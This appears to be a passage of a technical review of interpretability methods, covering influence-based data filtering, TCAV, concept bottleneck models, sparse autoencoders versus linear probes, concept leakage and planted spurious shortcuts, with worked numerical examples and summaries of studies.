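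The simpler, activation-based score described earlier gave the best result. Keeping the 5% of examples it rated safest produced the same instruction-following score, 67, and an evil score of 0.8. But the activation-based score sometimes failed completely on a dataset of mathematical mistakes, where the harmful examples looked nothing like the behaviour in question.

Concept Influence takes as long to compute as a standard influence function and uses the same inverse Hessian, so it improves the query but does not fix the problems with curvature, training noise or groups. It also relies on the direction representing the concept.

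### Removing the data and retraining

The most direct way to check an influence ranking is to remove the flagged examples, retrain, and compare the result with removing the same number of random examples. Removing a group usually has a larger effect than removing one example, so the effect is easier to distinguish from noise. The developer can also edit the flagged examples instead of deleting them, which worked better in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

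The random examples should resemble the flagged ones in other respects. Dai and colleagues matched each influential sentence with a random one of the same length and similar word frequency. Otherwise, removing longer sentences might have lowered accuracy by leaving less text. They retrained each model with the same starting parameters and data order as the original, and repeated the comparison with five different starts. They ranked the data using one set of test sentences and measured accuracy on another, so the result didn't depend on the sentences used for the ranking.

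Removing the influential sentences also did more damage than removing sentences found by keyword search. Another comparison tested whether the flagged sentences were specific to the behaviour or just useful for learning English in general. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 percentage points, while removing the evidence for a different pattern lowered it by 0.3.

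Retraining is practical for small models and for fine-tuning, but rarely for the full training of a large model. A developer can run the experiment on a smaller model instead, but the influential examples may differ.

If removing the flagged examples changes nothing, they may still have contributed, because other examples can teach the same behaviour. Dai and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers removed every sentence they could find that contained a grammatical pattern, and models usually learned the pattern almost as well without them.

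## Concept-based explanations: testing a model for human categories

Concept Influence represents a trait such as "evil" as a direction in a layer's activations, so someone has to find that direction first. Concept-based methods find such directions and use them to explain a model's outputs. A tester can look for a chosen concept in a trained model, or software can search for directions that people name afterwards. A developer can also build named concepts into a new model.

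### Testing a trained model for a concept

An engineer might want to know whether an image classifier's "zebra" score depends on stripes. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a test for this called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors).

1. The engineer collects a probe dataset of striped things, plus random photos for contrast. These don't have to come from the model's training data, and in one of the paper's tests 30 photos per concept were enough.
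2. The network processes all the photos, and the engineer records the activations of one layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two groups of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector v.
4. For each zebra photo x, the engineer computes the gradient of the zebra score h with respect to the layer's activations a(x), then takes its dot product with v:

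S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which S(x) is positive, which means that moving the activations slightly towards "striped" would raise the zebra score.

Suppose the layer has only two activations, the concept direction is (1, 0), and there are four zebra photos.

| Photo | Gradient | S(x) | Zebra score along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −1.0) | 0.5 | Rises |
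| 2 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.2 | Rises |
| 3 | (−0.1, 0.4) | −0.1 | Falls |
| 4 | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.3 | Rises |

The TCAV score is 3 out of 4, or 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if the third value were −10, because the score depends only on the values' signs. If the rest of the network is linear, every photo has the same gradient, so the score is either 0 or 1.

Even a random set of photos produces a direction. Reversing a direction turns every rise into a fall, so the four photos score 0.25 along (−1, 0). For the same reason, random directions score 0.5 on average. Kim and colleagues therefore train the classifier many times, typically 500, each time with a new batch of random photos, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. The test ruled out some directions for "dotted" that had scored highly for zebras.

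A small effect can pass the test. If scores vary by about 0.1 between runs, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs is more than four standard errors from 0.5. The test also can't show whether the striped photos share something besides stripes, because every run uses the same ones.

In two widely used image classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered for classifying fire engines, as expected, and that "female" mattered for classifying aprons. The networks had no labels for either concept. A saliency map might highlight a person's face in one photo of an apron, but it would not show which property of the face mattered or whether that property mattered in other photos.

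### Building the concepts in

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Since the developer designs the model this way, its explanations aren't post hoc.

Suppose a bank's model reads an application and predicts two concepts between 0 and 1, "stable job" and "manageable debt". It then computes

score = 2 × stable job + manageable debt − 2

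and approves the loan at 0 or above. An applicant with predictions of 0.3 and 0.9 scores −0.5, so the bank denies the loan. A loan officer who knows that the applicant's job is permanent can change the 0.3 to 1, which raises the score to 0.9.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) tested such models on grading knee arthritis from x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrow joint spaces. It also tested them on identifying 200 species of birds from photos, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models had a typical error of 0.42 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 3, about the same as a standard network's 0.44. They did somewhat worse on the birds, misclassifying 20% to 24% of photos, compared with 17.5% for a standard network.

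The experiment simulated a radiologist correcting the model by replacing its predicted concept values with those radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist worked with the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often one would notice which concepts were wrong.

How well corrections work depends on how the developer trains the model. If the two parts train together, they minimise

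label loss + λ × concept loss

When λ was too small, correcting the concepts slightly increased the error, because the values in the bottleneck no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after. When the two parts are trained separately, the second part learns from the recorded concepts. This version did best when Koh and colleagues corrected all ten concepts, but slightly worse than the other versions when they corrected none.

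Correcting a concept that the model predicted changes its final prediction but doesn't change the patient's condition. Koh and colleagues note that correcting the predicted swelling in a knee can make the model's arthritis grade more accurate even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

The main drawback is that someone has to label the concepts in the training data. This may be worth the effort when examples are scarce, since a bottleneck model trained on a quarter of the x-rays did about as well as a standard network trained on all of them. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes newer versions that avoid manual labels. These take concept names from a language model or a word list, then use a model that compares images with text to estimate how strongly each concept is present.

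### Discovering directions and naming them afterwards

TCAV and bottleneck models can only find concepts that someone thought to include. Discovery methods start from the data instead. Lee and colleagues describe one that cuts images of the same class into segments of several sizes and groups similar segments, such as patches of striped fur, into clusters. A person names each cluster, and TCAV can then test whether it matters to the class.

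Matrix factorisation looks for a small set of directions whose weighted sums reproduce the activations of many inputs. Suppose three inputs produce the activations (2, 2), (0, 3) and (2, 5). The directions (1, 1) and (0, 1) reproduce them exactly, as 2 × (1, 1), 3 × (0, 1), and the sum of those two. But (1, 0) and (0, 1) also reproduce them exactly, so accuracy alone can't determine which pair to use.

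A sparse autoencoder (SAE) settles this by preferring descriptions that use few directions at a time. In the example, (1, 1) and (0, 1) need four nonzero amounts for the three inputs, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) need five. An SAE is a small network that converts a layer's activations a into a longer list of numbers z, called latents, and then reconstructs the activations from them:

z = ReLU(Wₑ a + bₑ)

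â = W_d z + b_d

ReLU replaces negative values with 0. Each column of W_d is the direction that belongs to one latent. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the latents, so a larger λ usually leaves fewer of them active. Some versions instead limit how many can be active at once.

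SAEs usually have many more latents than the layer has activations, because networks are thought to represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own direction. Under this hypothesis, called superposition, a single neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. Once the SAE is trained, a language model typically reads the texts on which a latent is most active and writes a description of the latent, but this description may be wrong.

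Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions to test whether SAEs could recover them. When some directions were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four types of SAE explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common directions, so a model may represent a rare concept even if an engineer finds no latent for it.

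Nobody knows the true directions in a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which they had partly fixed the weights at random values. On standard tests scored from 0 to 1, the partly random versions did almost the same as the ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how easily the latents could be described, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. High scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own concepts. But the directions in one of the versions weren't really random, because each could move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8, and such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with a useful one.

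### Three claims about a concept

People often say "the model uses stripes" to mean any of three things, each of which can be true without the next: that stripes can be read from the activations, that the output is sensitive to them, or that the model used them for a particular photo.

Suppose a layer has two activations, a₁ and a₂, and a₂ measures how striped the photo is. If the output is a₁, a classifier can detect stripes perfectly from a₂, but a₂ has no effect on the output. If the output is a₁ + a₂, it is sensitive to stripes in every photo, even one without stripes, where a₂ is 0 and adds nothing to the output.

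TCAV can also miss a concept that the model uses, just as the gradient missed income above the bank's cap. If the output is a₁ + min(a₂, 1), TCAV would not count a photo with a₂ = 3, although removing the stripes would lower the output by 1.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| The concept can be read from the activations | A classifier recognises the concept in new examples | Linear probes, including the classifier in TCAV; SAE latents that match labelled examples |
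| The output is sensitive to the concept | The output changes when the activations move along the direction | TCAV for small moves; steering for large ones |
| The model used the concept in this case | The output changes when the concept is removed from this input's activations | Removing a direction and rerunning the model; editing a concept in a bottleneck model |

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a layer's activations. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), probes for laughter, emotion and accent reached an AUC above 0.99 in the middle layers. This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it to produce speech. Lee and colleagues point out that the probe is trained separately from the model and may rely on a correlation that the model doesn't use.

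Probes sometimes predict concepts poorly. When Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on their standard x-ray network, the typical error was 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. They add that even an accurate probe doesn't show how to change one concept in the activations without changing others. In a bottleneck model, the label depends only on the listed concepts, so you can edit one and see how the label changes.

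### Checking and correcting medical models

Kim and colleagues used TCAV on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, from photographs of the retina. For mild cases, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade had a relatively high TCAV score, and the model often graded these cases one step too high. A doctor who saw the results wanted the model to give these aneurysms less weight for mild disease.

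The TCAV result is consistent with the aneurysms causing the error, but doesn't prove that they did. An engineer could check by removing the aneurysm direction from the activations of the wrongly graded photos and counting how many grades change.

Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, removed suspected shortcuts during training. Their models read hospital discharge notes and predicted which patients would die within 30 days, as happened in about 1,830 of 49,832 cases. Such models may rely on templates, separators or other formatting. Mu and Chen trained SAEs with 8,192 latents and had a language model label each latent three times. If all three labels called it an artifact of formatting or anonymisation, unrelated to mortality, they subtracted its contribution from the activations of every token:

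new activations = a − Σ zⱼ dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction of latent j, and the sum covers all the suspected artifacts. They then fine-tuned the later layers on the changed activations. The table gives the AUC for two models and two types of SAE, with the activations changed at layer 11.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Artifacts deleted from the text | Artifact latents suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
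| ClinicalBERT | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 and 0.838 |
| Clinical-Longformer | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 and 0.864 |

Suppression gave the best result for each model, but deleting the artifacts from the text did almost as well for ClinicalBERT. With the second type of SAE, Clinical-Longformer did slightly worse than after ordinary fine-tuning. A control experiment gives better evidence that the choice of latents mattered. Blocking artifact latents improved ClinicalBERT's predictions, while blocking the same number of mortality-related latents made them worse.

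To explain a single prediction, Mu and Chen multiplied each latent's activity by the gradient of the output along its direction and summed the results over all tokens. This approximates the effect of removing the latent as the model processes that patient's note. On 30 notes, the approximation's ranking of latents had a correlation of 0.976 with the ranking from removing them, so the method supports claims about particular cases. Mentions of palliative care raised the predicted risk, and mentions of walking independently lowered it.

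Mu and Chen wanted to prevent failures when a model moves to a new setting, but all their notes came from one institution. No clinician checked the labels, and some of the suppressed latents may have carried useful medical information.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple probes

Engineers also use SAEs to inspect language models, and since 2025 several teams have compared them with simpler methods. For *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained some probes on SAE latents and others directly on the activations of a 9-billion-parameter language model.

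*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing* tests whether engineers do better when they can choose probes trained on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features as well as five standard methods. Adding SAE probes slightly reduced performance when data was plentiful, and didn't help when data was scarce or one answer was much more common than the other. When the probes could use information from every token, SAE probes beat the standard methods on 19.6% of tasks, but this fell to 8.7% when the comparison included a stronger standard probe.

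SAE latents did reveal faults in the datasets. One latent distinguished AI-written text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in the dataset ended with a full stop more often, so a classifier could succeed without recognising anything else about the writing. Kantamneni and colleagues later found the same fault with an ordinary probe, by checking which words in other texts activated it most.

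Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether probes could detect harmful requests in data unlike their training examples. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect. A single SAE latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes using about 20 latents fit it, but did distinctly worse than the linear probes on the new data. Probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations also did worse, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information. The team made SAE research a lower priority, though it had found SAEs fairly helpful for spotting misleading patterns in datasets.

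*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering, which means changing a model's activations so that its answers include a concept. One of the best detectors was a simple method that subtracts the average activations of examples without the concept from the average of those with it, and uses the difference as the concept's direction. Prompting was the best way to steer, and SAEs were not competitive at either task.

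Poor descriptions of the latents may explain part of the steering result. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched latents to the tags people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Steering with these latents worked nearly as well as a common form of fine-tuning, but not as well as prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best matches from each site, so the result doesn't show that a typical latent steers well.

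Newer discovery methods may be more dependable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) presents one whose directions vary less across training runs with different random seeds. It performs about as well as the best SAEs when a probe can use only one or five directions. The consistency across seeds makes results easier to reproduce, but the model may not use the directions that the method finds.

If an engineer already suspects a particular concept and has labelled examples, a linear probe takes less compute than an SAE and is usually at least as accurate. An SAE is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, because the engineer can find candidate concepts among its latents, such as the full stops in the AI texts. The engineer can then test each candidate by changing the input or removing its direction.

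## How the choice of examples and names defines a concept

Concept-based methods all depend on how someone defines the concept. For TCAV, an engineer picks the photos that represent "striped", and for an SAE, a person or a language model names the latents. Two people can reasonably make different choices, which can change the explanation even when the model is the same.

The "striped" direction in the earlier example was (1, 0), and three of the four zebra photos had a positive sensitivity. Suppose the engineer had collected photos of striped fabric, and a colleague repeats the test with photos of striped animals. Fur also raises the second activation, so the colleague's direction is (0.6, 0.8).

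| Photo | Gradient | Sensitivity along (1, 0) | Sensitivity along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −1.0) | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 3 | (−0.1, 0.4) | −0.1 | 0.26 |
| 4 | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.3 | −0.06 |

The TCAV score falls from 3 out of 4 to 2 out of 4, which is the average for random directions. The engineer would report that stripes matter to the zebra score, while the colleague would find no sign that they do. Both collections contain only striped things, so neither person made a mistake. A TCAV score therefore depends on the chosen examples as well as the model.

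### One network, two probe datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the choice of examples changes an explanation. They explained one network, which sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, using two public collections of labelled images, ADE20k and Pascal. A method that names neurons after the concepts that activate them gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on the collection. Neuron 239 was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

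Ramaswamy and colleagues also computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts from each of two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Yet both sets of vectors recognised their concepts well, with an average AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. The researchers suspect that the vectors differ because the collections contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. They advise using probe images that resemble the network's training data.

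When two datasets give different concept vectors, some of the difference may come from the classifier that finds the direction. If all striped photos have activations near (2, 2) and all others are near (0, 0), then (1, 0), (0, 1) and every direction between them separate the two groups perfectly. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, rotated fitted concept vectors and found that the classification loss stayed low over a fair range of angles. An engineer who finds low similarity between vectors from two datasets should therefore also compare vectors from two random halves of the same dataset.

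Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that many of the concepts were harder to recognise than the classes they were supposed to explain. One explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder for a classifier to learn than "bathroom". This casts doubt on the explanation, because a network that recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs probably isn't relying on bathtubs to do so.

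### Layers, related concepts and position

The meaning of a concept vector can vary even with a single probe dataset. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Explaining Explainability*, partly on Elements, a set of artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. They designed the classes themselves, so they knew which concepts should matter.

They first asked whether vectors from two layers are consistent, meaning that adding either one has the same effect on the network. If f is the part of the network between the layers, a₁ is the earlier layer's activations, and v₁ and v₂ are the two vectors, this requires

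f(a₁ + v₁) = f(a₁) + v₂

for every input. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this can hold only if f is linear, apart from a component that repeats exactly every time the activations move by v₁. A real network is unlikely to have this form.

TCAV scores from different layers can disagree. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although a classifier could identify shapes from either layer with over 93% accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues measure agreement with a score that is 1 if every layer gives the same sign, 0.5 if three layers out of four do, and 0 if the layers split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements, where 23% of the scores were 0.5 or lower, and 0.87 for a network trained on ordinary photographs, where 14% were. Testing one layer usually gives a representative answer, but an engineer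 has to test others to know whether it did.

A vector is entangled if it also represents a concept other than the one in its name. In one version of Elements, every red shape was a triangle, though triangles could have other colours. The concept "red" then received a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", but it had not when colours and shapes varied independently. The network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test images, so Nicolson and colleagues think it unlikely that it used red. Their evidence doesn't rule this out, because a network could treat red as extra evidence of a triangle and still recognise every triangle. Recolouring the shapes and rerunning the network would test this more directly.

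Position can also become part of a concept. When the probe images had stripes only on the left, the resulting vector represented "stripes on the left". Engineers can use this deliberately. For a class defined as striped triangles on the left, vectors for stripes on the left scored high, while vectors for stripes on the right often scored no better than random vectors. But if the stripes happen to be in the same position in all the probe images, the engineer may draw a conclusion about stripes in general that holds only for that part of the image.

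The contrasting examples matter as much as the examples of the concept. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to detect melanoma and computed vectors for signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular blood vessels. With random skin images as the contrast, the classifiers behind the vectors were right only 50% to 65% of the time. Using images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign raised this to between 60% and 75%. However, the vector for "regular vessels" was then more similar to the one for "irregular vessels" than to any other, probably because both captured the difference between visible vessels and none. The TCAV scores still linked irregular signs to cancer, as a doctor would expect, so judging them by plausibility would not have revealed the problem. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of vectors could give meaningful scores for the medical concepts.

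### Concept scores that carry hidden information

The named scores in a concept bottleneck model may not account for the whole prediction, because a score between 0 and 1 can hold more information than a yes or a no. Suppose the bank's model gives applicants without a stable job a "stable job" score of 0.30 if they live in a rich district and 0.31 if they live in a poor one. A loan officer reads both scores as "no stable job", but the second part of the model can use the difference to base its prediction on district.

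Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines it using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A concept leaks if its predicted score reveals more about the label, or about another concept, than its true value does.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. Their concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", but the data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value was always "no". A second network classified the digits as odd or even using only the two concept scores. The true values would have allowed 50% accuracy, but the network reached 69%. A slightly higher score for "is a 4" shows that a digit looks a little like a 4, which is a clue to what the digit is.

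They also showed that good performance can hide a missing concept. The correct label was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the bottleneck had scores for only two of the facts. If exactly one of those two is true, the label depends on the third, so no method that uses only their true values can exceed an AUC of 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because training had encoded the third fact in the scores for the other two.

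Leakage makes it risky to correct a concept by hand. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts. If the model has learned to encode signs of spread in the grade, a doctor who corrects the grade also changes the information about spread, and the recommendation may change for no medical reason.

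Rounding each score to 0 or 1 leaves much less room for hidden information, particularly if developers train the two parts of the model separately, but some may remain. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could still carry a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. Shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its class, so if the model still predicts the class well, it must be using other information. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage, while an older design that needs no manual concept labels leaked strongly. A low leakage score can mislead, however. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one architecture scored almost zero because it predicted the final label from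 the image rather than from its concepts.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. On a bird identification task with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed activations identified 73.3% and predicted the named concepts about as well. The two models also shared most of the five highest-weighted inputs for each species. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation of an accurate model is better than one of an inaccurate model.

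This is a good reason to use the more accurate model to identify birds. It is less convincing for a loan denial, because the applicant would see the named concepts but could not challenge the rest.

### Names written after the discovery

An SAE learns its directions before they are named. To check a name automatically, researchers usually ask a second language model to use it to predict where the corresponding latent will be active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this test can't distinguish a name for what the direction does from a name for something that merely occurs alongside it. A name of the second kind may fail on different data.

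Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, found such failures by changing the language. Karne tested latents that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose names described a meaning rather than a language or style. These latents failed to activate on the same sentence in Serbian up to four times as often as on an English paraphrase. Serbian is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and the latents failed on the Cyrillic version up to 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one, although the words were identical.

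Karne selected only latents that respond to English, so the fourfold gap is an upper bound, but the selection doesn't affect the comparison between alphabets. An auditor who monitors a latent named "violent content" might therefore miss violent content in Serbian, and the name wouldn't indicate this limitation.

Tests of how well a name fits a latent can also be flawed. Some use only texts that strongly activate the latent. If a latent responds only to dogs, the name "animal" would score as well as "dog" on such a test. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reports that many common measures fail basic checks for faults of this kind.

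In another common test, a language model reads a name and several short texts with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the name. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) noticed that the software marked more tokens in texts where the latent was inactive, an average of 3.6, compared with 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted the marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive texts, while the language models that read the names were right 83.8% of the time. Chen had given the rule the number of marks in the inactive texts, but a version without that number still reached 90.5%.

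Names do carry some information, however. Chen also had a model predict each latent's activity from its name on ordinary text without these clues. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activity, compared with 0.01 when Chen shuffled the names. Chen also did not find that published rankings of SAEs were wrong. The high scores are weak evidence for any particular name, and anyone who reports such a score should also report the score for shuffled names.

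### Concepts missing from the list

TCAV scores don't add up to a fixed total, so there is no gap to notice when a concept is left out. A missing SHAP score would leave such a gap, because SHAP scores satisfy completeness. If the zebra classifier relied mostly on dry grass, but nobody had collected photos of dry grass, a TCAV score of 0.75 for stripes would give no sign that a concept was missing.

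Other methods fit a linear formula that predicts the output from all the listed concepts, and a missing concept can distort the scores of the others. Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023) proved in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware* that an ordinary linear fit can give concepts substantial importance even when every concept on the list is irrelevant.

Making the list of concepts very long isn't a solution. In another setting from Piratla and colleagues, only one concept matters, and the chance that an ordinary fit ranks it first falls exponentially as the list grows. People also struggle with long lists. When Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 participants to identify concepts in images, the share they recognised fell from 72% with 8 concepts to 57% with 32, and most participants wanted no more than 32.

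Bjøru and colleagues warn against choosing concepts because they ought to guide the model, since this could hide unwanted behaviour. For example, a bank that tests its model for "stable job" and "manageable debt", but not for ethnicity, can find only acceptable reasons for its decisions, even if ethnicity also affects them.

### Sensitivity and effects in the world

Moving activations along a concept direction may not match any change to a real photo. Bjøru and colleagues compared TCAV with a causal method on a classifier that labels celebrity photos as attractive or not. For the causal method, they used an image generator to change one feature of a face and counted how often the label changed. The table covers women the classifier had labelled unattractive.

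| Change | TCAV score | Labels that changed to "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| Add arched eyebrows | 0.995 | 3.4% |
| Remove a big nose | 0.745 | 57.4% |
| Add a pointy nose | 0.660 | 35.0% |

The two columns could differ even if the concept directions were perfect, because TCAV counts even small increases, while a label changes only after a large one. But removing arched eyebrows changed 8.5% of the labels, more than adding them did, which is hard to reconcile with a TCAV score of 0.995 for adding them. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the eyebrow direction includes other features that tend to accompany arched eyebrows. The generator may also have altered more than the eyebrows, which could explain the mismatch.

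A change in the world can affect several concepts at once. In Bjøru and colleagues' causal model, makeup also changes how pointed the nose and how arched the eyebrows look. Adding makeup alone changed 35.3% of the classifier's labels for young women, and letting the other features change in response raised this to 41.0%.

### What the proposed remedies fix

Piratla and colleagues address noisy explanations by estimating the uncertainty of each concept score. Their method gives less importance to a concept that is hard to recognise in the images or that the model doesn't seem to represent. This helps when the probe dataset is small or unclear. It wouldn't make the engineer and the colleague agree, since each could collect a million photos and become very certain of a different direction.

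In *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024) take definitions from public databases that link concepts to one another, such as WordNet and Wikidata. A user who types "house" chooses among a building, a television series, a style of music and the lower house of the US Congress. The software then retrieves examples and offers broader or narrower concepts, such as "building" or "cottage". Tětková and colleagues report that the resulting concept vectors are accurate and robust. The user still chooses the meaning, but others can look it up and repeat the test.

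Asking several people to label the examples shows how far they agree, but averaging their answers can hide a disagreement. The average of (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) is (0.8, 0.4), which gives the zebra photos sensitivities of 0, 0.28, 0.08 and 0.12. The TCAV score is 3 out of 4, the same as the engineer's, but photo 3 now has a positive sensitivity and photo 1 doesn't. Reporting each person's result separately would avoid this.

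A developer can check whether a list is missing concepts, though not which ones, by measuring how much of the prediction the listed concepts cover. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a list complete if the input adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known. The check should use the concepts' true values, because predicted scores can hide a gap that the true values show, as happened in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with three facts.

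Causal concept models come closest to estimating what a change in the world would do, but building them requires more decisions. Bjøru and colleagues used a language model to decide the direction of some causal links. In their graph, gender influences whether someone smiles, which they admit is arguably not a true causal process. When they used only the graph and the data, without assuming exact equations, the 41.0% for makeup became a range from 40.1% to 44.2%. The choice of equations therefore mattered little in this case, but the range is valid only if the graph is right.

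### Disagreements about data and about words

More data can settle many of these disagreements. Adding red squares and circles would separate "red" from "triangle", adding flipped photos would remove a position that the examples share by accident, and testing Serbian sentences would show where a latent stops responding.

The engineer and the colleague can find out why they disagree by labelling the same photos. If their labels match, they mean the same thing by "striped", and pooling their photos of fabric and animals would give them a shared direction. If one counts a tartan blanket as striped and the other doesn't, they disagree about what the word means, and adding photos won't resolve that.

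Loan officers may also define "stable job" differently. One may mean a permanent contract, and another may mean five years with the same employer. The bank can test its model with both definitions and may find that the model is sensitive to only one. The bank can't tell from this result which definition it should use when it tells an applicant that their job isn't stable enough.

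## Explanation types tested on the same planted fault

The failures described so far mostly come from studies of one family at a time, each with its own models and data. To compare families, researchers can plant the same fault in a model and see which explanations reveal it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) does this for attribution, concept and influence methods. In its example, an engineer receives a model that detects knee arthritis from X-rays. The model relies on a hospital's tag in the image, and the engineer has no reason to suspect it.

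### Planting the shortcut and checking that it worked

Adebayo and colleagues trained models to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and dog photos into ten breeds. They added a shortcut to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

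A model may not use a shortcut in its training data, so the researchers measured how much each model relied on it. They took images that had no shortcut and that the model assigned to some other class, added the shortcut, and measured the fraction that the model then assigned to the shortcut's class. If adding the tag to 100 X-rays of older children changes the model's prediction to "pre-puberty" for 90 of them, its spurious score is 0.9. They called a model faulty if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every shortcut and class.

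They then made three comparisons. To test whether a method finds a known shortcut, they compared its explanations of the faulty model's output on images containing the shortcut with an ideal explanation that highlights only the shortcut. To simulate an engineer who doesn't know about the shortcut, they used images without it and compared the faulty model's explanations with the normal model's. If the two look alike, the explanations would not alert the engineer. To test for false alarms, they added the shortcut to the images and checked whether the normal model's explanations resembled the faulty model's.

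### Attribution finds the tag, even where it doesn't matter

The scores for attribution maps measure how alike two maps look, where 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays. In it, "three methods" means the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

| Maps compared | Tag: three methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
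|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model and ideal map, shortcut present | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Faulty and normal models, shortcut absent | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Faulty and normal models, shortcut present | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |

A high score is good in the first row and bad in the other two. All four methods highlighted the tag when it was present, and guided backpropagation did so best. But they also highlighted it in normal models, where the maps had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 with the ideal map for a faulty model. An engineer who saw such a map could wrongly reject a normal model. Some of these false alarms may reflect a real but weak response to the tag, because the spurious score counts only cases where the tag changes the decision. A model would still be classed as normal if the tag slightly raised its pre-puberty score without changing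 the decision.

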